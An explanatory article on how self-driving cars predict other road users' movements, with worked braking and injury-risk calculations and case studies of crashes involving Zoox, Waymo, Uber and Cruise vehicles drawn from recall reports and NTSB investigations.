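# Prediction error and life-or-death decisions in self-driving vehicles

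## How a self-driving car decides, and which decisions can kill

A self-driving car uses its own computers to steer, accelerate and brake in traffic. After decades of experiments, passengers in several American cities can hail one with nobody at the wheel. Alphabet's Waymo is the largest US operator, with roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Its fleet has covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller fleet of purpose-built robotaxis. Tesla has put its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in some US cities, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

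A self-driving car must commit to a path and a speed now, but whether that choice is safe depends on what other people do over the next few seconds. Human drivers solve the same problem mostly without noticing it.

### Who is driving, and where

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated conditions. Driver assistance can look much the same from the kerb and can also steer and control speed, but NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, stresses that the human driver must remain fully engaged. The usual numbering, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Driver assistance that both steers and controls speed is Level 2, while ADS covers Levels 3 to 5, where the system's task includes avoiding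 crashes. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to take over, but at Level 3 a person must still be ready to do so when the system prompts them.

Tesla sells both supervised and driverless cars. About 1.3 million of its cars carry the supervised version of its software, according to Sina's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk that Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave in June 2026. In those cars, an alert human may brake if the software makes a wrong forecast. In a Cybercab, the software has to recover by itself. Waymo therefore calls the plan of improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy a "false summit", and argues that a system matures only once it alone is responsible for the driving. Waymo has an obvious interest in that argument, but supervised and driverless cars do differ in what happens after a mistake.

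A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to drive in. One company might choose mapped city streets at up to 45 mph, in rain but not in snow. A safety claim holds only inside that domain, and a system that drives well there may be useless a few miles outside it.

### A car creeps out of a driveway

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling along a city street at 45 mph, about 20 metres per second. Sixty metres ahead on the right, a car is pulling out of a driveway at walking pace, 1 metre per second. Its front bumper is 2 metres short of the robotaxi's lane. These numbers are illustrative, but the situation is close to one that Zoox described to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

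*The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a Zoox text reprinted by CleanTechnica, divides the driving task into five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Localization finds the robotaxi's position on its map, which establishes what lane it is in and where the driveway meets the street. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. It also includes tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next. The prediction stage needs these tracks because they show movement that a single image can't, such as a car in the driveway having moved forward half a metre in the last half-second.

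The best account of the next step is an older one, Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once*. The software draws the scene from above, with the robotaxi at the centre, as an image of about 60 layers. Some layers record positions and lanes, while another might record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, since people with phones walk differently. A neural network uses this image to predict a range of possible paths for every moving road user, with a probability for each path. The forecasts reach up to about 8 seconds ahead, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second.

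The planner uses these weighted forecasts to choose the robotaxi's path and speed. In the driveway case, the robotaxi might hold its speed, brake, or slow a little and steer right to pass behind the other car once that car has pulled across. Control then converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake force, and the cycle starts again.

A human driver might notice that another driver is looking the wrong way, but the planner receives only what the earlier stages pass on, and its only information about the other driver's intentions is the forecast. If the forecast gives a 95% chance that the other car will pull out, passing behind it is a sensible plan. If the car stops instead, it blocks the planned path. Zoox's recall report describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in the Las Vegas collision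 that prompted the recall, the robotaxi had slowed and steered right for a car that then stopped.

### Why the car cannot wait and see

It is tempting to ask why the software forecasts at all, when it could watch the other car and respond to what it does. The arithmetic of braking rules that out. At 45 mph, hard braking of 7 metres per second squared takes almost 3 seconds and 29 metres to bring the robotaxi to a halt. Half a second for computing and for the brakes to bite adds another 10 metres. Of the 60 metres available, that leaves 21, which the robotaxi covers in about one second. It must therefore start to brake within a second if it is to be sure of stopping short of the driveway. By then the other car has crept one metre forward and is still a metre outside the lane, and its driver may not have decided what to do. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would take 67 metres,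 so the time for a comfortable stop has already gone. (All of these figures are illustrative as well.)

A robotaxi could avoid guessing what other drivers will do by braking hard for every car in every driveway, but then nobody could use it and drivers behind would keep running into it. So it has to make some judgement about the other driver before it sees what that driver does.

Sensors can measure another car's position and speed, but its driver's intention has to be inferred from clues such as a turned wheel or a slight dip of the bonnet under braking. Kai Wang, who directed Zoox's prediction team at the time of the Amazon Science account, had plenty of training data, because recordings show where everyone went and don't need labelling by hand. His team's difficulty was that "the future is inherently uncertain". More data can teach a network how often drivers in a given position pull out,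 but it can't reveal what a particular driver will do.

The robotaxi's own behaviour also affects what other drivers do. If it slows, a driver in a driveway may take that as an invitation to pull out; if it holds its speed, the driver may wait. A forecast needs to account for this effect. Zoox's engineers were therefore connecting prediction and planning in both directions, so that the planner could use forecasts of how others would respond to each possible action. In one of their demonstrations, the forecast changed depending on when the robotaxi entered a junction. Other cars yielded in some versions, and in one the software predicted a collision.

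### Several futures, each with a probability

The simplest prediction method, called constant velocity, assumes that each road user will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. It works well enough on a motorway. For the creeping car, it always predicts that the bumper will enter the lane in two seconds, and it cannot represent a driver who is about to stop.

A more sophisticated model that gives a single best guess has a different weakness, because it can average outcomes that are far apart. If 70% of drivers in this position pull out and 30% stop, then after three seconds the first group might be 4 metres into the road and the second 1 metre short of it. The average is 2.5 metres into the road, where hardly any car will be. A planner that avoided that spot could still hit the car in either of the likely positions. It needs both paths and their probabilities, because the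 cautious response to a 30% chance of a stationary car differs from the response to a 1% chance.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that the kind of accuracy a predictor needs depends on the scene. Where traffic flows steadily, it needs to be accurate about the one likely path. At a crossing with several vehicles, they want it to cover every plausible manoeuvre, so that the planner can act early and conservatively. Their argument makes it easy to overlook that this broader coverage helps only if the probabilities are roughly right. If the predictor overestimates the chance that each parked car will pull out and each pedestrian will step off the kerb, no path is clear and the robotaxi stays where it is.

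Road users also respond to one another. If a cyclist is about to pass in front of the same driveway, a predictor might give the cyclist and the driver each a 50% chance of going first. Treating these forecasts as independent implies a 25% chance that both go at once, but in reality one of them nearly always gives way. Predictors can avoid this error by forecasting the pair together. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a Waymo method that does this, under the heading "Driving as a Conversation". The model builds each path from small units of motion, much as a language model builds a sentence from words, and each road user's next move can depend on what the others have just done.

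### When one network does everything

In an end-to-end model, one learned network turns sensor data into a driving plan, replacing the sequence of separate stages. Tesla's is the clearest example. Elluswamy described a network that runs 36 times a second on video from seven cameras, along with navigation, motion and sound data. He said the input, including 30 seconds of history, comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which the network divides its data. The network outputs two tokens, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration.

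The network described above passes no forecast to a planner, but the safety of its commands still depends on what other drivers do. In the driveway case, holding speed is safe only if the other car stays out of the lane, and steering right to pass behind it is safe only if it keeps going. If the network's command is wrong for what the other driver does, it causes the same collision that a wrong explicit forecast would have caused. Engineers then have a harder time finding the mistake, because there is no recorded probability to show that the network treated pulling out as nearly certain.

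Tesla answers this objection by training the same network to produce readable outputs alongside the controls. These outputs include the objects around the car, the space they occupy, the probabilities of interaction with other road users, and reasons in ordinary language. They are useful for debugging but weaker as proof of why the car acted, because a steering command may not have depended on the probability displayed next to it.

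The line between end-to-end and hybrid self-driving systems is less clear than the industry suggests. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi on the end-to-end side and describes Waymo's approach as hybrid. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explaining that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, by sending error signals back through all of it, and that such a system can still have separate parts. Waymo trains its own system this way, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its three large parts. One network quickly fuses the sensor data into objects, and another, derived from Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A third uses both results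 to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. As of 2026, Zoox still lists prediction as a separate function and adds an independent collision check. Wayve promotes a single network, but its diagram shows a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, but it also has a rival design to defend, and Axios noted that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. A stronger argument against pure end-to-end systems is that they are harder to check. If a system outputs which objects it found and where it predicts they will go, engineers can compare both with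 what happened. They can check much less if it outputs only a steering angle.

### Which decisions can kill

A self-driving car decides all day when to yield, brake, wait or proceed. Most of the decisions that can kill are ordinary judgements of this kind. Dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit seldom arise on real roads.

Elluswamy gives an example of how ordinary a life-or-death decision can be. A car comes to a puddle and can either drive through it or briefly cross the centre line to go round. He calls this a "mini trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from one set of victims to another, though here nobody has to be hurt. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, the state of the road and whether anything is coming. Crossing the line may make the ride more comfortable and is harmless if the other lane stays empty, but it may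 kill someone if the system's forecast of an approaching motorcycle is wrong.

Waiting is also a decision, and it carries risks. A robotaxi that stops in a 45 mph lane to let a car out of a driveway may be hit from behind, or may encourage that driver to cross into a lane where traffic has not stopped.

A good outcome does not show that the judgement was good either. Most drivers who creep forward do stop, so a car that always held its speed past them would look competent for thousands of miles, until someone pulled out. A single success or crash is therefore weak evidence of how well a system decides, and its crash rate is a more useful measure.

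Decision reliability is the probability that judgements of this kind avoid harm over a stated exposure, meaning a given number of miles in a given operational design domain. If harmful errors occur independently and at a steady average of one every M miles, the probability of getting through m miles without one is

R = e^(−m/M).

If a system makes one injurious misjudgement per million miles, R is 99% over 10,000 miles. Over 2 million miles, which a large fleet can cover in a week, R is 13.5% and the expected number of such injuries is two. The software is the same in both cases, so a reliability figure is meaningless without the mileage it covers. If a car has to judge twice per mile whether someone else will give way, it must avoid harm in 99.99995% of those judgements to limit harmful errors to one per million miles.

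Zoox reports its risk in similar units, as miles per collision of any severity, per injury and per death. It counts harm to anyone inside or outside the robotaxi. Its total also includes hardware faults and mistakes by remote staff, so it covers more than decision reliability, which concerns only driving judgements.

The formula uses a constant rate for simplicity, but real rates vary with the road. Zoox, for example, found that its driveway fault could occur only above 40 mph, so no amount of driving on 25 mph streets would have revealed it.

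## Calculating what a wrong or late prediction costs

Miles per injury doesn't distinguish a bruised knee from a fractured skull. How badly a collision injures someone depends largely on the car's speed at impact, and a bad prediction raises that speed by delaying braking. Basic physics is enough to calculate impact speed from the delay, but estimating injury from impact speed requires crash records and is much less precise.

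### From lost time to impact speed

Even a car that judges everything correctly needs room to stop. For the t seconds in which the software computes and the brakes begin to bite, the car carries on at its original speed v and covers vt metres. It then slows at a steady rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres, so the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

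Take a to be 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The braking part then comes to 9 metres from 25 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. A half-second delay adds 6 metres at 25 mph and 9 metres at 40 mph. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked examples below.)

Now suppose the forecast is wrong, and the car starts to brake τ seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time. It has thrown away vτ metres of the distance it needed. Putting what remains into the standard equation for constant deceleration gives

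v_impact² = v² − 2a(v²/(2a) − vτ) = 2avτ,

and therefore

v_impact = √(2avτ).

The formula applies only up to τ = v/(2a), which is 0.8 seconds at 25 mph and 1.3 seconds at 40 mph. If τ is longer, the car reaches the obstacle before it has begun to slow, so it hits at speed v.

If a car traveling at 40 mph has just enough room to stop, braking half a second late means it hits the obstacle at about 25 mph. A car traveling at 25 mph with just enough room to stop also hits at 25 mph if it brakes a full second late, because it reaches the obstacle before it starts braking.

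A half-second delay in braking matters because a car loses most of its speed late in the stop. Halfway through a 23-metre stop from 40 mph, it is still doing 28 mph. If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of an obstacle, braking a tenth of a second later, the interval between one Zoox forecast and the next, means hitting it at 11 mph.

A small error in a pedestrian's predicted position can delay braking. A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 metres per second, so a forecast that places her 0.7 metres behind where she will be is half a second late. If the planner brakes only when the forecast shows her in the lane, the car will start braking half a second late too.

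Only the delay past the last safe moment to brake matters, though. The robotaxi approaching the driveway at 45 mph has about one second before it must brake. If its software wrongly predicts for half a second that the other car will pull across, and then corrects itself, the robotaxi can still stop in time. If the error lasts a second and a half, the robotaxi brakes half a second late and hits the stopped car at about 26 mph. The same prediction error in metres can therefore be harmless at one distance and dangerous at another.

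The formula can mislead because it gives a higher impact speed for stronger brakes. A car with stronger brakes reaches its last safe moment to brake later, when it is closer to the obstacle. At 40 mph, braking half a second too late produces an impact at 19 mph on a wet road where the car can manage only 4 metres per second squared, compared with 25 mph on a dry road. But the last safe moment comes 40 metres from the obstacle on the wet road and 23 metres from it on the dry one. A car that waits until 23 metres on the wet road hits at 26 mph, whereas on the dry road it would just have stopped. When the distance is fixed, v_impact² = v² − 2a × distance is the safer equation to use.

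### From impact speed to a pedestrian's injuries

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024; published in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 2025) provides the newest US injury curve. Monfort and Mueller, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over and investigators had estimated the impact speed. Crash databases contain too many severe cases because people who walk away often don't call the police, so they weighted their cases to match the national distribution of injuries.

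They measured injury on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which scores a person's worst injury from 0 to 6. A score of 3 counts as serious. For a pedestrian of average age, hit by a vehicle of average height, their formulas reduce to

P(serious or fatal) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(s − 42.8)))

P(fatal) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123(s − 42.8)))

where s is the impact speed in kilometres per hour and 42.8 is the average in their sample. An impact at 25 mph is 40.2 km/h, which gives a 33% risk of serious or fatal injury and a 3% risk of death. Combining these formulas with the late-braking formula gives the cost of lost time:

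| Braking starts late by | Impact speed from 25 mph | Serious or fatal | Fatal | Impact speed from 40 mph | Serious or fatal | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9 mph | 4% | under 1% | 11 mph | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.25 s | 14 mph | 9% | under 1% | 18 mph | 15% | under 1% |
| 0.5 s | 20 mph | 19% | 1% | 25 mph | 33% | 3% |
| 1 s | 25 mph | 33% | 3% | 35 mph | 70% | 18% |

Two systems with the same average braking delay can kill very different numbers of pedestrians. Suppose one system always brakes half a second late at 40 mph, and another brakes on time in half of its encounters and a full second late in the rest. They would seriously injure or kill nearly the same share of the pedestrians they encounter (33% and 35%), but the first would kill about 3% and the second about 9%. Engineers who want to prevent deaths therefore need to look at the longest delays, even if those are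 rare.

The risk also varies widely between people and between vehicles, which the averages in the table don't show. At 25 mph, the full formula puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 21% for a 20-year-old and 56% for a 75-year-old. Bonnet height matters more as speed rises. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk rose from 9% at 15 mph to 52% at 35 mph for a vehicle as tall as the median car, and from 11% to 91% for one as tall as the median pickup. A high, flat front hits the torso and tends to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path. Putting the same software into a taller vehicle therefore makes each late prediction more dangerous.

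The serious-injury figures are more reliable than the fatal ones. Tefft's older curve for the AAA Foundation, based on crashes from 1994 to 1998, reaches a 10% risk of death at 24 mph, while the new curve reaches it only at 31 mph. At 25 mph the two differ by a factor of about four, although they converge at higher speeds. Another limitation is that most of the new cases come from cities. The 2024 preprint's discussion also mistakenly gives the serious-injury risk at 30 mph as 67%, while its own curve puts it at 50%.

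Safety researchers often treat a 10% risk of serious or fatal injury as the limit for a "safe" impact speed, which is 15 mph on the new curve. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that most studies use 10% because nobody can identify the speed at which the risk is zero, and accepts that some people will still die below the limit. For a self-driving car, 15 mph is a useful design target for the collisions it can't avoid, but meeting that target doesn't make a collision acceptable.

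### People inside vehicles

Impact speed is a poor guide to what happens to people in a car, because it leaves out what the car hits. Crash researchers use delta-V instead, which is the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. The occupants have to undergo the same change, and belts and airbags can only spread it over a little more time. If two vehicles collide and move off together, conservation of momentum gives

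ΔV₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the mass of the vehicle in question and m₂ the mass of the other one. Suppose a robotaxi of 2,400 kg runs into the side of a stationary car of 1,600 kg at 25 mph. The robotaxi's delta-V is 10 mph and the other car's is 15 mph. The people in the lighter car get the worse of it, and they also have only a door between them and the robotaxi's bumper.

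The same formula shows why pedestrians need a separate curve. If that robotaxi hits an 80 kg adult at 25 mph, its delta-V is less than 1 mph. The pedestrian undergoes nearly all of the change in velocity, and the robotaxi's passengers may feel little more than the braking.

Researchers at Autoliv, a maker of seat belts and airbags, used crash data to find the speeds that keep the risk of serious injury to 10%. The speeds were 25 km/h (16 mph) where cars meet pedestrians, 20 to 25 km/h where they meet cyclists or motorcyclists, and 55 km/h (34 mph) for cars in head-on impacts. The difference gives a sense of how much protection a car body provides. A prediction error that would leave the occupants of another car with bruises may break a motorcyclist's leg, so a planner shouldn't weigh errors equally for all road users.

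### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, is still investigating. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest public account. The Waymo had dropped off a passenger at the school, turned into 24th Street and reached 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo, and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

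No prediction system could have predicted the child's path before detecting her. Until she emerged, a system could at most have predicted that somebody might step out, given the school, the time of day and the line of cars.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and had slowed to under 6 mph at impact. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed.

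Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of any car's speed by the same amount. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. A car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped short of the child, because 15² is only 225. A car travelling at 25 mph, the limit at that spot, would have hit her at √(625 − 253), or about 19 mph. This underestimates the faster car's impact speed, because that car would have travelled farther before its brakes took hold.

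On the new curve, an adult's risk of serious injury is about 3% at 6 mph and 17% at 19 mph. Those percentages shouldn't be used for a nine-year-old, because Monfort and Mueller excluded children, who are shorter and so are hit by a different part of the vehicle.

At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the Waymo braked for about 3.6 metres before it hit the child and needed another half a metre to stop. It would have stopped in time if it had braked 0.07 seconds sooner or approached at a little under 16 mph instead of 17. The child came from the car's left and was close to its right side when it hit her, so she might have got past a slightly slower car.

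According to Waymo's reference model of human responses, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, compared with the Waymo's 6 mph. Victor (2021) describes the modelled driver as unimpaired, with eyes always on the conflict. If both braked equally hard, the Waymo began to brake about 0.3 seconds before the modelled human would have. That is a real advantage, and many actual drivers would do worse than the model. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have done much more harm.

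But the comparison starts from "this same situation", which apparently includes the speed of 17 mph. It tests how quickly the car reacted to the child, not whether an attentive person would have been driving that fast past a queue of parents dropping off children. US regulators are investigating that second question. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation five days after the crash, the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how the system is meant to behave around school zones, whether it obeys their speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. According to the NTSB, the collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The Waymo was therefore within the 25 mph limit, but it would have stopped in time if it had been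 going 15 mph.

NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the crash aligned with the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users. This would show when the software first treated the child, or the gap between the cars, as a threat. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. As of September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and gave no probable cause. For now, the case for greater caution therefore relies on calculations. Approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 would have shortened the braking distance by about 0.9 metres. Braking 0.12 seconds sooner would have saved the same distance, and either change would have been enough to stop short of the child. The car could, however, have slowed to 15 mph before she came into view.

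### The cost of braking for nothing

Although slowing down is valuable, a car that brakes at the slightest doubt can endanger whoever is behind it. Suppose a motorcyclist follows a robotaxi at 40 mph with a gap of 10 metres, which is close but common in city traffic. The robotaxi brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a threat that doesn't exist. The motorcyclist takes a second to react and then brakes just as hard. During that second, the robotaxi slows by 7 metres per second and the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres. Both then slow at the same rate, so the motorcyclist keeps closing at 7 metres per second and hits the back of the robotaxi at that relative speed, about 16 mph.

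That is the top of the range in which Autoliv estimated a motorcyclist's risk of serious injury at 10%. Its research covered collisions with the front of a car, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the risk of hitting the back of one.

Whether a false alarm causes a collision depends largely on how hard the car brakes and for how long. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the motorcyclist brakes at 7, a gap of less than 3 metres is enough to avoid contact. If the robotaxi brakes hard but the software cancels the alarm after half a second, a gap of 3.5 metres is enough. The false alarms that injure people are those that make the car brake hard for about as long as a person takes to react.

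Two collisions of this kind led to a Zoox recall (25E-019) in March 2025. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, both happened within five days in April 2024, and in each a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind after the software braked too hard. Both vehicles had a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, the software braked for a cyclist alongside just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, the software braked because it "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with a motorcyclist who had been riding between lanes, came up quickly, and crossed behind the Zoox from left to right.

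In San Francisco, the software caused a collision by trying to avoid one it had wrongly predicted. A person in the driver's seat didn't prevent either crash. A safety driver can brake when the software fails to, but has almost no time to undo a hard stop that has already begun.

Zoox introduced interim measures within a day of each crash and released new software to its test fleet in July 2024 and to its driverless vehicles that November. The company and the regulator, NHTSA, interpreted the crashes differently. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely to arise and the resulting harm was minor. It said it filed the recall voluntarily, in light of NHTSA's position and to be transparent.

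Severity was the weaker part of Zoox's argument. A rider who hits a braking car has no bodywork to protect them, and a slightly smaller gap or slower reaction can turn a minor crash into a severe one. On likelihood, Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or ever occurred on its driverless vehicles. But its chronology gives no mileage, and a small test fleet could easily go months without another motorcyclist close behind at the wrong moment.

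## Finding how predictions go wrong from crash and recall records

Official records seldom trace a crash back to a prediction the car made. They do for Zoox's hard stop for a motorcyclist in San Francisco and for a few other cases, one of them fatal. Each case is easiest to follow in order, from what the car observed to what it predicted, what it planned, and what it hit.

Most of the evidence comes from Part 573 reports, in which manufacturers notify NHTSA of a safety defect. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so they have often fixed them before they file. There is also a full federal investigation of the fatal crash.

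### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a 45 mph road, away from any crosswalk but under street lights. A test operator sat in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the car's data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

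| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
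| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The woman was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her, which left ample room to stop. At the recorded speeds, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the last safe moment to brake was about two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

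The forecasts went wrong because they depended on the labels. Uber's software assigned each object a goal based on its label. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it, and that an unknown object, which had no goal, would stay where it was. The software refined this prediction using the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The woman was crossing the road throughout, yet after each change the software had no record of her movement. When a label lasted long enough for some history to accumulate, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

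Correctly labelling the woman as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's fleet had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times. If the software had tracked the woman without interruption, even the crude constant-velocity method would probably have predicted seconds earlier that she would enter the car's lane.

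By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected the emergency, but it then held off braking for a second. Uber called this delay "action suppression", and it applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than the software's limits allowed. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. Zoox's motorcycle crashes show that this worry was reasonable. But the car did not alert the operator until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact.

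After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. It also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had begun full braking half a second after recognising the emergency, it would have hit her at about 31 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an adult's risk of death is about 30% at the higher speed and just under 10% at the lower one.

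Uber relied on the operator to catch such errors. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance down lasted from six seconds to one second before impact. Nothing blocked her view of the woman during that time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn, and it seldom checked the video from inside its cars.

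The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It started to brake only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to brake for pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed.

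The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's repairs reveal more about the software than that finding, which omits that the software had been wrong about the woman for more than four seconds. The company changed the software to keep each object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake hard even when that could only soften a crash. It also removed action suppression. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

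### Braking for the wrong collision

Braking as soon as a collision looks likely can cause a crash, although the Tempe crash is a strong reason to do it. On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end crash. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on, and hit the right rear of the robotaxi, which had stopped in the junction.

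Cruise argued that its software had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision. Police found the other driver mostly at fault. Both may be right, but the software's forecast of a right turn relied heavily on a lane marking, and the other driver was already ignoring the speed limit. The other car's speed was also evidence against a right turn. At 40 mph, a curve with a 15-metre radius (an illustrative figure) requires about 21 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake sharply before turning. If the software had given more weight to the possibility that the car would go straight on, it would have rated stopping in the middle of the junction as much less safe.

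Cruise reported one such incident in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A single event leaves the underlying rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 22,000 to one in 5 million. The total also includes turns in which nobody was speeding towards the robotaxi in the wrong lane. If somebody did so in only 50 turns, for example, the software failed in 2% of those cases. Cruise evidently didn't find the low overall rate reassuring enough, because it disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet until it had new software.

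### A bus that bends and a pickup towed backwards

Cruise's next prediction recall followed a crash on 23 March 2023, when one of its cars drove into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco, at about 10 mph according to The Robot Report. The car had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section swung across and hid the front one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it.

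This time the software labeled the bus correctly and treated its two sections as connected. But it gave more weight to an assumption about the front section, which it couldn't detect, than to what it detected of the rear section. The rear was directly ahead and slowing, which should have been enough to make any following car brake.

The fault was also new, as Cruise had introduced it in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. Mileage from before that release was therefore no evidence that the fleet could follow an articulated bus safely. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash.

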